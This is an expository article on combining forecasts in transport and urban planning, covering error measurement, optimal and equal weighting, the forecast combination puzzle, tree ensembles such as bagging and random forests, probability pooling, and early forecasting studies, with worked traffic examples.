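# Combining forecasts in transport and urban modelling

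## What combined forecasts are and what planners forecast

Combining forecasts means making one forecast out of several, most simply by averaging them. Transport and city planners forecast things such as how many vehicles a road will carry, how many people will take the bus, and how many households a district will have in thirty years. They could use more than one model for most of these questions, but they tend to rely on a single model and discard the others, even when the difference in accuracy was small. Wu and Levinson (2022) complain about this in *Ensemble Models of For-Hire Vehicle Trips*, a study of ride-hailing in Chicago and New York.

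Suppose a city plans a bypass, and three models forecast its traffic at 17,000, 21,000 and 28,000 vehicles a day. The planner can pick the model with the best reputation, average the three and plan for 22,000, or report the range and let the council decide how much capacity to build. Wu and Levinson (2021) point to this last use in their review of combined forecasts, *The ensemble approach to forecasting*. Actual traffic can still fall outside the range. If all three models start from the same population forecast and the city grows faster than that, the road may well carry 31,000 vehicles a day.

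Suppose the bypass opens and the counters record 24,000. The models missed by 7,000, 3,000 and 4,000, and their average missed by 2,000, less than any of them. If the count had been 20,000, the model that predicted 21,000 would have been closer than the average, but the planner could not have known the count when she had to choose.

### Measuring error

The error of a forecast is the forecast minus the outcome, so a forecast of 17,000 against a count of 24,000 has an error of −7,000. One road is not enough to judge a model. Suppose a model's errors on four roads are +1,000, +3,000, +2,000 and +2,000. Its bias is its average error, +2,000, which means it overpredicts on average. Its variance is the average squared distance of the errors from that bias, 500,000, which corresponds to a typical scatter of about 700 vehicles. Its mean squared error is the average of the squared errors, 4,500,000.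 This equals the square of the bias (4,000,000) plus the variance (500,000), so a model can have a large mean squared error because of bias, variance or both. Squaring also gives large errors more weight, so one error of 4,000 adds as much to the total as sixteen errors of 1,000.

The result of averaging two models also depends on how their errors move together. Correlation measures this on a scale from −1 to +1. Suppose the first model errs by +1,000, +3,000, +2,000 and +2,000 on four roads. If the second errs by +2,000, +4,000, +3,000 and +3,000, the correlation is +1 and averaging leaves the scatter unchanged. If it errs by +3,000, +1,000, +2,000 and +2,000, the correlation is −1 and the average errs by exactly +2,000 on every road. Averaging has then removed the scatter but not the bias, which both models share. Real models lie between these extremes, often close to +1. *Forecast combinations*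 (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of fifty years of this literature, notes that forecasts rarely fall on opposite sides of the truth, because forecasters usually build them from overlapping information with similar methods.

All these numbers make a model look better than it is if the modeller computes them on the data she used to fit it. To avoid this, she can hold out some of the data. With counts from 100 roads, for example, she fits the model on 80 and scores it on the other 20. Which data she holds out also matters. Wu and Levinson split their data on 794 Chicago census tracts by place rather than by date. A tract that was busy in March is busy in April, so with a split by date, a flexible model could have scored well by memorising which tracts were busy.

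### Three things that go by the name of ensemble

A forecast built from several component forecasts is called a "combination" in some fields and an "ensemble" in others. "Ensemble" also refers to some rather different practices, and evidence that one practice works is not automatically evidence that another does.

The bypass is an example of averaging different models. The components come from separate models, perhaps with separate data, and the forecaster only has to decide how much weight to give each one. A simple average gives them all the same weight. Estimated weights are based on the components' past errors or their fit to data. When the forecaster leaves the separately fitted models unchanged and estimates only the weights, the method is usually called model averaging in transport. Statisticians also use that term for a wider family of methods that allow for doubt about which model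 is right.

Weather services instead run one model many times from slightly different starting points. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began doing this operationally in late 1992, with 33 runs, three times a week, out to ten days ahead. Small uncertainties in today's measurements can grow quickly in an unstable atmosphere, so forecasters can be fairly confident only if the runs stay close together. A transport modeller can likewise run one model with different values for fuel prices or population growth. The spread of results then shows how much the uncertain inputs matter, but a mistake in the model's equations affects every run. ECMWF partly addressed this problem in 1998, when it also began to vary the model's treatment of small-scale processes such as clouds.

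The remaining kind of combined forecast comes from machine learning, which combines many small models into a single prediction method. The small model is usually a decision tree, a sequence of splits (does the household own a car? does it live within 500 metres of a station?) that ends in a prediction. Trees are easy to fit but unstable, since changing a few cases can produce a quite different tree.

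Bagging, described by Breiman (1996) in *Bagging Predictors*, makes use of that instability. From a data set of, say, 1,000 households, a modeller draws 1,000 at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some households appear more than once and others not at all. The modeller fits a tree to this sample, repeats the process 25 or 50 times, and then averages the trees' predictions or, where the outcome is a category such as car or bus, takes the category that most trees predict. On five data sets with numerical outcomes, bagging cut the mean squared error on held-out cases by between 21% and 46%. These gains depended on the component models being unstable. When a method's predictions hardly change from one sample to the next, averaging has little effect, and Breiman found that bagging could make such a method slightly worse.

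A random forest adds one more piece of chance. At every split, the algorithm may choose only from a small random selection of the variables, which stops all the trees from seizing on the same one. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, showed why that helps when the outcome is a category. Let *s* be the average lead, as a share of the trees, of the right category over the most popular wrong one, and let *ρ* be the average correlation between trees in how they get cases right or wrong. The forest's error rate can then be no higher than

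*ρ*(1 − *s*²) / *s*².

With *s* at 0.6 and *ρ* at 0.2, the upper bound is about 36%, and halving the correlation halves the bound. Breiman thought the bound was loose and useful mainly for showing which two quantities matter. Each tree also has its own held-out data, because its random draw leaves out about a third of the cases.

Boosting builds trees one after another, each meant to correct the errors of the earlier ones. AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire devised in 1995, fits a small tree, gives more weight to the cases it misclassified, and fits the next tree to the reweighted data. It repeats these steps, then takes a weighted vote of the trees. Gradient boosting, which Friedman (2001) set out in *Greedy Function Approximation*, extends the idea to numerical outcomes. If the trees so far predict 20,000 vehicles for a road that carries 24,000, the algorithm fits the next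 tree to the difference of 4,000, adds a fraction of that tree's prediction to the running total, and repeats. The later trees predict corrections rather than traffic, whereas a planner combining three consultants' models would start with three complete traffic forecasts.

In stacking, the components are again complete models, and a second model combines their predictions. Wolpert (1992) proposed the method in *Stacked Generalization*. In a common version, the modeller splits the data into three parts, fits the first-level models on two of them, and uses those models to predict the third. She repeats this with each part held out in turn, so that every case has predictions from models that were not fitted to it. She then fits the second model, the meta-learner, to predict the true outcomes from those predictions. If the meta-learner is flexible enough and has enough data, it may, for instance,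 give a component more weight in the suburbs than downtown because that component is more reliable there.

One combined forecast can be an input to another. Wu and Levinson stacked five models of ride-hailing trips, and two of them, a random forest and a gradient boosting machine, were already combinations of decision trees. A planner who has chosen a random forest as her single best model is already averaging hundreds of trees, as Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2022) explain in their encyclopedic review, *Forecasting*. But she has not combined it with a model that rests on different assumptions.

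### Separate beginnings

The best-known early example of combining forecasts comes from a 1906 weight-judging competition, where Francis Galton found that the average of 787 guesses was remarkably close to an ox's true weight. In economics the modern literature starts in 1969, when Bates and Granger combined forecasts of airline passengers and gave a formula for the weights. Wang and colleagues count nearly 14% of all published papers on forecasting as concerning combinations by 2021. Meteorologists developed the idea separately. *Roots of Ensemble Forecasting* (Lewis, 2005) traces it from Eric Eady's doubts in the early 1950s about forecasting from a single supposedly exact starting state, through Edward Lorenz's work on the limits of prediction, to Edward Epstein, who in the late 1960s worked out how to forecast the average and the spread of the weather together, long before computers could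 run real ensembles. The two traditions had so little contact that Wu and Levinson credit weather forecasting with the invention, while Wang and colleagues begin with Galton, Bates and Granger. Transport took up the idea late: in 2021 Wu and Levinson still found that the field knew little about ensembles and made little use of them, and Hess and van Cranenburgh's *Combine and conquer*, a study of model averaging for conditions outside the range of the original data, dates from 2026.

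### What planners forecast, and when they find out

Planners make at least four kinds of forecast, which differ in subject and horizon. The most important difference for judging whether combining forecasts works is how soon the outcome can be observed.

Traffic control centres forecast flows and speeds minutes or hours ahead, to set signals or warn drivers, and can check the forecasts the same day. A road sensor that reports every fifteen minutes provides about 35,000 observations a year, enough to test many combinations of forecasts and to re-estimate the weights as conditions change.

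Planners use travel demand models to forecast trips and the means of travel. The standard model has four steps. Planners first applied the whole sequence in the Chicago Area Transportation Study in the 1950s, and by 1977 a US textbook, *An Introduction to Urban Travel Demand Forecasting*, described it as the traditional process. *The Four Step Model* (McNally, 2007) applies the steps to a small invented city.

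1. Trip generation estimates how many trips start and end in each zone. In McNally's example a household with a middle income and one car makes 7.0 trips a day, and a low-income household without a car makes 3.4. A zone with 320 of the one-car households therefore gets 2,240 daily trips from them.
2. Trip distribution links the starts to the ends, with fewer trips between places that are slow or costly to travel between.
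3. Mode choice divides the trips between each pair of zones among car, bus, train and other means of travel.
4. Route assignment puts the trips on actual roads and transit lines, and slows each road down as it fills.

In *Four-Step Travel Model*, MWCOG, the Metropolitan Washington Council of Governments, describes a version of the model with 3,722 zones, for which the software has to find paths between about 13.9 million pairs of zones. MWCOG also feeds the congested speeds from the last step back into distribution and mode choice. In the basic model, which has no such loop, congestion can change a driver's route but not her destination, means of travel or decision to travel at all. Even with a loop, McNally writes, most applications have no guarantee that the repeated passes will settle on a consistent answer.

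Modellers can test parts of these models immediately by predicting the choices of surveyed households that they held out of the fitting. But a forecast for a road's tenth year of use can't be checked for a decade or more, and few people go back to check it. McNally remarks that data collection, fitting and forecasting can take years, which apparently leaves little time for checking the models afterwards.

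Planners forecast land use and population even further ahead, by twenty or thirty years, and can check these forecasts against a later census. The forecasts are also inputs to travel models. In most American practice, planners forecast where homes and jobs will be without feedback from the travel model, then treat that forecast as fixed. If three travel models use the same land use forecast, its error affects all three, and averaging their results will not remove it.

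An unconditional forecast describes what will happen, while a conditional forecast describes what would happen if a stated policy or set of assumptions held. Planners call a consistent set of such assumptions a scenario. The bypass forecasts are conditional on the bypass being built, so if the council drops the project, nobody will learn which of the three models was right. Even if the bypass is built, its effect can't be observed directly, because the case for a policy rests on the difference between outcomes with and without it, and only one of those outcomes occurs. McNally concludes that the four-step model has done moderately well in the aggregate but has failed most of the policy tests that matter.

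Suppose a city plans a toll on an existing road. One model predicts 24,000 vehicles a day without the toll and 19,000 with it, a reduction of 5,000. Another predicts 21,000 without it and 19,000 with it, a reduction of 2,000. The city introduces the toll and counts 19,000 vehicles a day. Both models predicted the traffic with the toll correctly, but the count doesn't show which was right about the reduction.

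## Why combining reduces error, and when it does not

If the outcome is 100 and two forecasts of it are 90 and 120, their errors are −10 and +20, and their squared errors, 100 and 400, average 250. The simple average of the two forecasts is 105, and its squared error is 25. The difference of 225 comes from the distance between the forecasts. Each lies 15 from their average, and 15² is 225.

The same subtraction works for any outcome and any number of forecasts:

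squared error of the average = average squared error of the components − average squared distance of the components from their average.

The last term is never negative. A planner who does not know which model is best, and would otherwise pick one at random, can therefore expect a smaller squared error from the average, unless all the models give the same forecast.

As with the bypass, one of the models may still be closer than the average. Greater distance between forecasts also doesn't by itself make the average more accurate. If the forecasts are 90 and 140, the spread term rises from 225 to 625, but the components' average squared error rises more, from 250 to 850, so the squared error of the average rises from 25 to 225. Two forecasts on the same side of the outcome, such as 110 and 120, also give 225, because their errors don't cancel.

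### The best weights for two forecasts

A planner with a record of past forecasts can weight each model using the size of its errors and how they were correlated with the other models' errors. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, used past errors in this way to weight two forecasts of airline passengers. Their formula applies to unbiased forecasts.

Call the standard deviations of the two errors (the square roots of their variances) *s*₁ and *s*₂, and the correlation between the errors *r*. With a weight of *w* on the first forecast and 1 − *w* on the second, the variance of the combined error is

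*w*²*s*₁² + (1 − *w*)²*s*₂² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*r s*₁*s*₂.

Plotted against *w*, this is a U-shaped curve. Its lowest point is where the slope is zero:

2*w s*₁² − 2(1 − *w*)*s*₂² + 2(1 − 2*w*)*r s*₁*s*₂ = 0.

Collecting the terms in *w* gives the best weight for the first forecast,

*w*₁ = (*s*₂² − *r s*₁*s*₂) / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*r s*₁*s*₂),

and putting that weight back into the first expression gives the variance

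*s*₁²*s*₂²(1 − *r*²) / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*r s*₁*s*₂).

The minimum variance of the weighted combination can't exceed the variance of either forecast, because the possible weights include *w* = 1 and *w* = 0, which use one forecast alone.

Now suppose the standard deviations are 10 and 12, in hundreds of vehicles a day, so that the first model alone has a variance of 100 and the second 144. The table shows the results of combining them at three correlations. The last column uses a shortcut that sets *r* to zero in the weight formula, which makes each forecast's weight inversely proportional to its variance. The weights here are 0.59 and 0.41.

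| Correlation | Best weight on first forecast | Variance, best weights | Variance, simple average | Variance, shortcut weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 59 | 61 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 87 | 91 | 88 |
| 0.9 | 1.29 | 98 | 115 | 111 |

When the correlation between the two forecasts' errors is 0.5, the best weight on the worse forecast is 0.32, and even the simple average is more accurate than the better forecast. When the correlation is 0.9, the simple average is less accurate than the better forecast, and the best weight on the worse forecast is −0.29.

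The second model gets a negative weight because, at this correlation, it makes much the same errors as the first, only larger. When the second forecast is above the first, both are therefore more likely to be too high. If the models forecast 20,000 and 21,000 vehicles, the best combination is about 19,700, below both. *The forecast combination puzzle*, by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, shows that the weight becomes negative once the correlation exceeds the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, which here is 10/12, or 0.83.

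This weighting lowers the variance from 100 to 98, but the gain depends on getting the correlation right. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the planner uses the weights for 0.9, the variance is about 107, and she would have done better with the first model alone.

The simple average needs no such estimates, and its variance is (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + 2*r s*₁*s*₂)/4. It beats the better forecast when that is less than *s*₁², which means when

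*s*₂² + 2*r s*₁*s*₂ < 3*s*₁².

If two models' errors have standard deviations of 10 and 12, their simple average is more accurate than the better model only when the correlation between the errors is below 0.65. If the models are equally accurate, averaging helps at any correlation below 1. If their errors are uncorrelated, averaging helps as long as the second model's standard deviation is less than about 1.7 times the first's, but at a correlation of 0.5 the limit is 1.3 times.

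### More forecasts, and the errors they share

Käso (2020), in *About the theory of simple average forecast combinations*, writes the variance of an average of *N* unbiased forecasts as

(average variance) / *N* + (average covariance) × (*N* − 1) / *N*,

where the covariance of two errors is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. If every model has an error variance of 100 and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the average covariance is 50. Two models then give a variance of 75, four give 62.5 and ten give 55, but no number of models gets below 50. At a correlation of 0.9, ten models give 91, so the last nine have removed less than a tenth of the variance.

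A rather poor model is valuable in a combination if its errors differ from those of the other models. If three models each have an error variance of 100, and the correlation between each pair's errors is 0.9, their average has an error variance of 93. Adding a fourth model with an error variance of 144, but with errors uncorrelated with the others, reduces the average's error variance to 61.5.

Models also overlap because they use the same public information, and a simple average then gives that information too much weight. Wallis (2011) returns to Granger's analysis of this problem in *Combining Forecasts*. For example, four forecasters might start from a published traffic forecast of 20,000 vehicles, and each might know one local fact that the others don't. A new warehouse will add 1,000 vehicles, a new school 500 and a housing estate 700, while a closing shop will take away 200. Their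 forecasts are 21,000, 20,500, 20,700 and 19,800, which average 20,500. But the facts together add 2,000, so the right forecast is 22,000. The average counts the published forecast in full but only a quarter of each private fact.

A planner who knows the published figure can correct this by multiplying the average by four and subtracting the published figure three times: 82,000 − 60,000 = 22,000. The result is higher than all four forecasts. It is right only if the facts are separate, because if all four forecasters had heard about the same warehouse, the calculation would count it four times.

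A simple average keeps any bias that its components share, as in the example with errors on four roads. So does any other combination whose weights sum to one, because its error is the weighted sum of the components' errors. Even with a negative weight, a shared bias of 2,000 vehicles remains, since 1.29 × 2,000 − 0.29 × 2,000 = 2,000. A shared bias can also make the gain from averaging matter less. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, averaging cuts the variance from 100 to 91. With a shared bias of 2,000 vehicles, whose square is 400 in the same units, it cuts the mean squared error only from 500 to 491.

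Some of the reported success of combining comes from biases in opposite directions cancelling. In *Pooling of Forecasts*, Hendry and Clements (2002) rework another of Bates and Granger's examples, an index of British gas, electricity and water output from 1950 to 1965. A straight-line trend underpredicted the index by 2.1 points on average, and an exponential trend overpredicted it by 1.1. Their squared errors summed to 263.3 and 84.4. Combining them with a weight of 0.16 on the straight line reduced the sum to 78.8, so adding the much worse forecast helped. Hendry and Clements then corrected each forecast by the average of its own past errors. The corrected exponential trend alone scored 77.0, and no mixture with positive weights on both corrected forecasts did better. The forecaster could therefore have achieved the whole gain by correcting one model. This correction requires a record of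 past errors, which a planner forecasting traffic on her city's first toll road doesn't have.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Simple averages often beat combinations whose weights are estimated from past errors, even though the best possible weights would do at least as well as equal ones. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, and Wang and colleagues, in their review, describe simple combinations as hard to beat.

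The most popular explanation is that forecasters have to estimate the standard deviations and the correlation in Bates and Granger's formula, often from a few dozen past outcomes, and so end up with the wrong weights. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to this estimation error. Their simulations also support ignoring the correlation when estimating weights, the shortcut in the table above.

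Claeskens and colleagues explain in theory how estimating the weights can add error to a combined forecast. An error in the weight moves the combined forecast by that error times the gap between the two forecasts. If the best weight is 0.68, the planner uses 0.88, and the forecasts are 5,000 vehicles apart, the combined forecast shifts by 1,000 vehicles. When the estimated weight is independent of the forecasts, the extra variance is the variance of the weight times the variance of the gap. When the weight depends on the forecasts, for instance because the planner used the same data to fit the models and the weights, the combined forecast can be biased even if the individual forecasts are not.

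Claeskens and colleagues also measured the effect of estimating the weights in a simulation with a million repetitions, using 30 past values each time. When the two forecasts were equally good, the estimated best weights gave a variance 3–4% higher than the simple average, while the shortcut weights gave almost the same variance as the average. When one forecast was much better than the other, both kinds of estimated weights gave a lower variance than the simple average, by up to about 15%. So estimation error can explain why simple averages do better, but only when there was little to gain from unequal weights.

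Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, calculated how much the best weights could improve on a simple average when models have equal error variances and no correlation or best weight is negative. The simple average can have a mean squared error at most 11% above that of the best combination with three forecasts, and at most 25% above it with four. In the unusual worst case for three, two models have unrelated errors and the third has a correlation of 0.5 with each, so the best combination ignores the third model and averages the other two. If those two have a correlation of 0.3, and it is still best to ignore the third, averaging all three increases the error by less than 6%. Elliott found increases above 100% with ten forecasts, but those cases combine a few independent models with several near-copies of one another.

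Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, compare these possible gains with the error added by estimating the weights. In the conditions most favourable to estimated weights, the expected added error is about (*m* − 1)/*T* of the mean squared error, where *m* is the number of forecasts and *T* the number of past outcomes. For two forecasts and 30 outcomes that is 3.3%, in line with what Claeskens and colleagues found.

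The rule also applies to the earlier example, where the best weights give a variance of 87 and the simple average gives 91. With ten past outcomes, estimating the weights adds about a tenth to the 87, which raises the variance to about 96, so the simple average is better. With a hundred outcomes, the estimated weights give 88 and are the better choice. The two methods perform equally well at about 22 outcomes. A road sensor that reports every fifteen minutes produces 22 readings in under six hours, although consecutive readings are too similar to count as separate evidence. A city that opens one large road a year would need more than two decades to collect 22 outcomes, and it would probably have replaced its models by then.

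When Elliott and Liao drew sets of correlations at random, again with equal variances and no negative correlations or weights, the vast majority of possible gains from unequal weights were below 5%. With seven forecasts and 100 past outcomes, nearly all the gains were smaller than the error added by estimating the weights. They based these conditions on a long-running American survey of professional forecasters, whose forecasts of economic growth had similar error variances and strongly correlated errors. Among 6,648 groups of three forecasters, the simple average beat estimated weights on new data in about half. Three travel models built on one city's data may resemble those forecasters, but unequal weights could help more when combining a travel model with a simple trend, because their errors may be less alike.

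The simple average does worst when some forecasts are redundant, so Elliott suggests a compromise in which the forecaster tries the average of every possible subset and keeps the subset that did best in the past. On an earlier selection of 9,015 groups from the same survey, this method was the worst of three in only 12% of groups, against 29% for the simple average and 59% for estimated weights. It therefore suits a planner who mostly wants to avoid a bad result, although it was the best method in 27% of groups, about as often as estimated weights (28%) but far less often than the simple average (45%).

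#### Breaks

Hendry and Clements look to structural breaks, sudden shifts in the conditions behind the data, to explain why combining succeeds. They doubt that estimation error explains much of the success. In their main example, two variables drive the outcome and each model includes only one of them.

Suppose traffic depends on both jobs and car ownership, but one model uses only jobs and another uses only car ownership. If the two variables normally rise together, the car-ownership model's estimate of the effect of car ownership will include some of the effect of jobs, and so will be too large. If car ownership then jumps while jobs stay the same, that model will forecast too much traffic. The jobs model will forecast too little because it leaves out car ownership, so the errors will largely cancel when the forecasts are combined.

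In a simulation with this structure and 20 past observations, the models had mean squared errors of 2.52 and 1.64 after the break. The simple average had an error of 0.31, and the estimated best weights had an error of 0.34. Without a break, the estimated weights did slightly better than the simple average, with an error of 0.27 against 0.29. The result after the break depended on the two variables normally rising together. When they normally moved in opposite directions, the same break pushed both models' errors the same way. The simple average then had an error of 1.94, worse than the better model's 1.64, while the estimated weights had an error of 1.49.

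Repeated breaks cause a further problem for estimated weights. A model that past breaks did not affect gets a large weight, so the combined forecast becomes less accurate when a later break does affect that model. A simple average limits the damage because it never relies on one model. However, errors cannot cancel when a break makes every forecast wrong in the same direction. If a pandemic empties the roads after the models have made their forecasts, every forecast is too high, and so is any average of them.

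#### Weak tests and unhelpful comparisons

Another possibility is that estimated weights are often better but forecasters fail to detect it. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) examines the statistical tests that researchers use to compare combinations. Two combinations of the same models tend to have similar errors even when their weights are far apart, and variation in the models' own forecasts easily hides the difference. In one simulation, the best weight on the first forecast was 0.25, so equal weighting was clearly wrong. With fewer than 1,000 observations, half for fitting and half for testing, the test detected this in less than half of the trials.

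So a study that finds no significant difference between estimated and equal weights has not shown that they are equally good. This argument explains the ties in the literature better than it explains the cases where the average had a clearly smaller error. Estimation error or breaks explain those cases more naturally. The argument matters for transport because few cities have close to 1,000 completed forecasts to compare.

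Frazier and colleagues also propose a remedy: estimating the models and the weights together, in one step. Forecasters usually fit each model to do well on its own and then look for weights. When they are estimated together, each model can be fitted to capture what the others miss. This removed the puzzle for daily returns on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. But the method requires access to the inside of every model, so a planner who has only the finished forecasts from three consultants can't use it. Fitting everything at once also amounts to building one larger model.

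Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, object to treating the simple average as a safe choice. They distinguish two purposes of combining. When one forecast is about as good as any combination could be, the forecaster only wants to match it without knowing which one it is. When each model leaves out something different, the forecaster can aim for a combination that is more accurate than any of them. This second aim requires estimating a set of weights, which unavoidably adds error. That error grows much faster with the number of forecasts than the error added by finding the best one.

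The simple average can do badly when one forecast is the best possible. Suppose one model captures everything predictable about the outcome, leaving an error variance of 100, and the other always predicts the historical mean. If the predictable part of the outcome also has a variance of 100, the average of the two forecasts has an error variance of 125. More data won't reduce this error, because half the weight always goes to the historical mean, which adds no information to the first forecast.

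Qian and colleagues suspect that simple averages have looked robust partly because researchers removed the poor models before averaging, and partly because they had less reason to publish when the average failed. Their solution is to add the simple average to the pool as another candidate forecast and base its weight on past performance.

The most important reason to use equal weights for long-range transport forecasts is probably that estimating unequal weights from few past outcomes introduces error, while the possible gain is small because the models are similar. This supports equal weights among models that have all passed some test of competence, but it is no reason to include a model the planner already knows is bad.

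### Restricting the weights

Forecasters can also make estimated weights less erratic by restricting their values in advance. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (Zou, Vasnev and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual restrictions and finds that researchers choose among them rather arbitrarily. Most methods require the weights to sum to one and to lie between zero and one, as they do in a simple average.

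Requiring the weights to sum to one keeps a combination of unbiased forecasts unbiased. It also removes one source of correlation between errors on successive days. If the weights sum to 0.95, the combination underpredicts by 5% on average, which is 1,000 vehicles on a day with 20,000 and 2,000 on a day with 40,000. Busy days tend to follow busy days, so large errors tend to follow large errors. However, if all the models overpredict by 10%, weights that sum to 0.91 would correct the bias. Under the restriction, the forecaster has to correct the forecasts before combining them.

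Banning negative weights matters most when the forecasts are highly correlated, because the formula tends to produce negative weights then. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the ban changes the weights from 1.29 and −0.29 to 1 and 0. Zou and colleagues explain that the ban has the same effect as reducing the estimated variances and covariances before calculating the weights. Here the original formula gives weights of 1 and 0 if the covariance is 100 instead of 108 and the second variance is 128 instead of 144. In effect, the planner has treated part of the measured overlap between the models as noise. If the original estimates were exactly right, the ban raises the variance of her combined forecast slightly, from 98 to 100. If the true correlation was 0.8, the ban lowers it from 107 to 100.

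### Combining probability forecasts

A forecast can also be a probability distribution, which shows how likely each level of traffic is. Combining distributions affects uncertainty differently from combining single numbers.

Say that one model's distribution for a new road centres on 40,000 vehicles a day and another's on 50,000, and that both are bell curves with a standard deviation of 4,000. For each level of traffic, the planner averages the two probabilities. The result centres on 45,000. Its variance, as Wallis sets out, is the average variance of the components plus the variance of their centres around the combined centre:

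4,000² + 5,000² = 41,000,000.

The combined distribution has a standard deviation of about 6,400. It is wider than either component because the models disagree. It has two low peaks, one near each model's forecast, with a slight dip at 45,000. If both models had centred on 45,000, the combined standard deviation would have stayed at 4,000.

Whether a standard deviation of 6,400 is too wide depends on how far the planner trusts the original distributions. If both have the right width and the forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of the two central forecasts has an error with a standard deviation of about 3,500. The averaged distribution would then be too wide, since its standard deviation is at least 4,000 even when the two forecasts are identical. But under those conditions the gap between the forecasts has a standard deviation of only 4,000, so a gap of 10,000 would be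 very unusual. Such a gap suggests that at least one model is overconfident or biased, which favours the wider distribution.

The planner could instead multiply the two distributions, using a method called the logarithmic pool. She takes the square root of each probability density, multiplies the two together, and rescales the result so that the total probability is one. For these two models, the result is a single bell curve centred on 45,000, with a standard deviation of 4,000. Averaging gives the same central forecast, but the tails differ a great deal. The chance of more than 50,000 vehicles is about 25% with averaging and about 11% with the logarithmic pool. If the road needs another lane above 50,000, the choice of method could determine whether the city builds it.

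The planner can also give the distributions unequal weights. In Bayesian model averaging, she starts with a probability that each model is the right one, updates it according to how well the model fits the data, and uses the updated probabilities as weights. If the first model ends up with 0.8 and the second with 0.2, the combined distribution centres on 42,000 and has a standard deviation of about 5,700. If she had chosen only the more probable model, she would have reported 40,000 with a standard deviation of 4,000 and left out the other forecast. Steel (2019), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, warns that selecting a single model usually understates uncertainty in this way. His examples include research on capital punishment, where different modelling assumptions produced estimates ranging from 20.9 lives saved per execution to 63.6 lives lost.

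Bayesian weights depend on the probabilities the planner starts with. Steel notes that the weights are often quite sensitive to the assumptions made before seeing the data, and that this sensitivity does not disappear as the data accumulate. The method also spreads probability only over the models the planner includes, so it can't correct a mistake that they all share.

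## What forecasting records and competitions show

Bates and Granger studied one-month-ahead forecasts of the total distance that the world's airline passengers flew each month. Barnard had already forecast this series by two methods in 1963. One was exponential smoothing, which moves the last forecast part of the way towards the latest outcome. If the last forecast was 200, the outcome was 220 and the fraction is 0.3, the next forecast is 206. The other was the Box–Jenkins method, in which an analyst studies the series and chooses an equation that predicts the next value from earlier values and errors. The simple average of the two forecasts had a smaller error variance than either, as Clements (2017) recounts in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*. The obvious extension, according to Granger (2001), was to ask whether a weighted combination would do even better.

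For 1953, *The Combination of Forecasts* reports an error variance of 196 for exponential smoothing, 188 for Box–Jenkins and 150 for their simple average, a fifth lower than for Box–Jenkins alone. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.56 between the two methods' errors. At that correlation, the best fixed weights would have been 0.48 for exponential smoothing and 0.52 for Box–Jenkins, and the variance would still have been about 150.

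A forecaster doesn't know the best weights in advance, so Bates and Granger also examined ways of calculating them from past errors and updating them each month. Simmons (1985) counts five such schemes in *The Development and Evaluation of a Forecasting System that Incorporates ARIMA Modeling*, a dissertation on automatic forecasting. Three of them ignore the correlation between the methods' errors and use past squared errors in place of the variances. If one method's squared errors over the last twelve months sum to 2,400 and the other's to 1,600, the weights for next month are 0.4 and 0.6. The other two schemes also use the estimated covariance of the errors. A forecaster who uses only the last few months of errors can respond quickly when one method deteriorates, but her weights will also fluctuate without good reason.

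### The component to beat

Bates and Granger's other example, the index of utility output, shows how much the assessment of a combination depends on what it is compared with. The combination was more accurate than the exponential trend when the straight line had a weight of 0.16. But Clements points out that this weight comes from the full set of errors up to 1965, so no forecaster could have used it at the time. He also lists both trends' errors for each year, so readers can calculate how other strategies would have done. The calculations below use equal weights for 1950, when there were no earlier errors on which to base the weights.

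| Strategy, 1950–1965 | Sum of squared errors | Possible at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0.16 on the straight line | 79 | No |
| Exponential trend throughout | 84 | Yes, but nobody knew it was better |
| Whichever trend had the smaller past squared errors | 96 | Yes |
| Weights inversely proportional to past squared errors | 103 | Yes |
| Simple average | 110 | Yes |
| One trend picked at random (expected score) | 174 | Yes |
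| Straight line throughout | 263 | Yes |

The two combinations that a forecaster could have made were less accurate than the exponential trend but far more accurate than a random pick. Choosing by past performance did slightly better than combining here. At the end of 1961, however, the straight line had the better record, with squared errors of 34 against 73, and it then underpredicted the next year's output by 7 points.

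The best component is a hard standard for a combination to meet because no one knows which component is best until after the outcomes. Which one comes out best is also partly luck. If ten methods are equally good, one will still have the smallest error on any finite set of data, so a combination can lose to it without losing to a better method. A forecaster who does not know which method is best should therefore compare the combination's error with the average error of the components, which is what she can expect from choosing one at random.

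The squared error of a simple average is never larger than the average squared error of its components, as the subtraction in the previous section shows, and the same is true of absolute errors. So when a study finds a simple average more accurate than its typical component, only the size of the gain is informative. In *Combining Forecasts*, Armstrong (2001) compiled 30 such comparisons and found that equal weights reduced error by 12.5% on average, with a range of 3% to 24%. Averaging five unbiased, equally accurate forecasts whose errors have correlations of about 0.7 would reduce error by about 12.5%.

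If the forecaster has a record of past errors, the most useful comparison is between a combination and the method she would have selected from that record. Hibon and Evgeniou made this comparison in 2005. *On the evolution of the forecast combinations and the pooling ideas* (Sung, 2015) quotes their conclusion that the best possible combinations were no more accurate than the best possible individual forecasts, but that combining was less risky in practice than selecting one method. The comparison requires many series, because one bad year in a single series, such as the utility index, can reverse the order of the strategies.

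### From 106 series to 100,000

In 1974 Newbold and Granger tested forecasting methods on 106 series of economic statistics and company sales. They compared Box–Jenkins with two automatic methods: Holt–Winters, a form of exponential smoothing that also tracks the trend and the seasons, and stepwise autoregression, which predicts a series from its own earlier values and drops those that don't help. Box–Jenkins was more accurate than either automatic method on a sizeable majority of the series, but it needed a skilled analyst and much more time. According to Simmons, a combination of the two automatic methods compared more favourably with Box–Jenkins than either did alone.

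A discussant from Birds Eye Foods said that even with a few hundred products, nobody could attend to each one. For such a company, the realistic alternative to combining forecasts was a single automatic method, so it mattered little that an expert might have done better.

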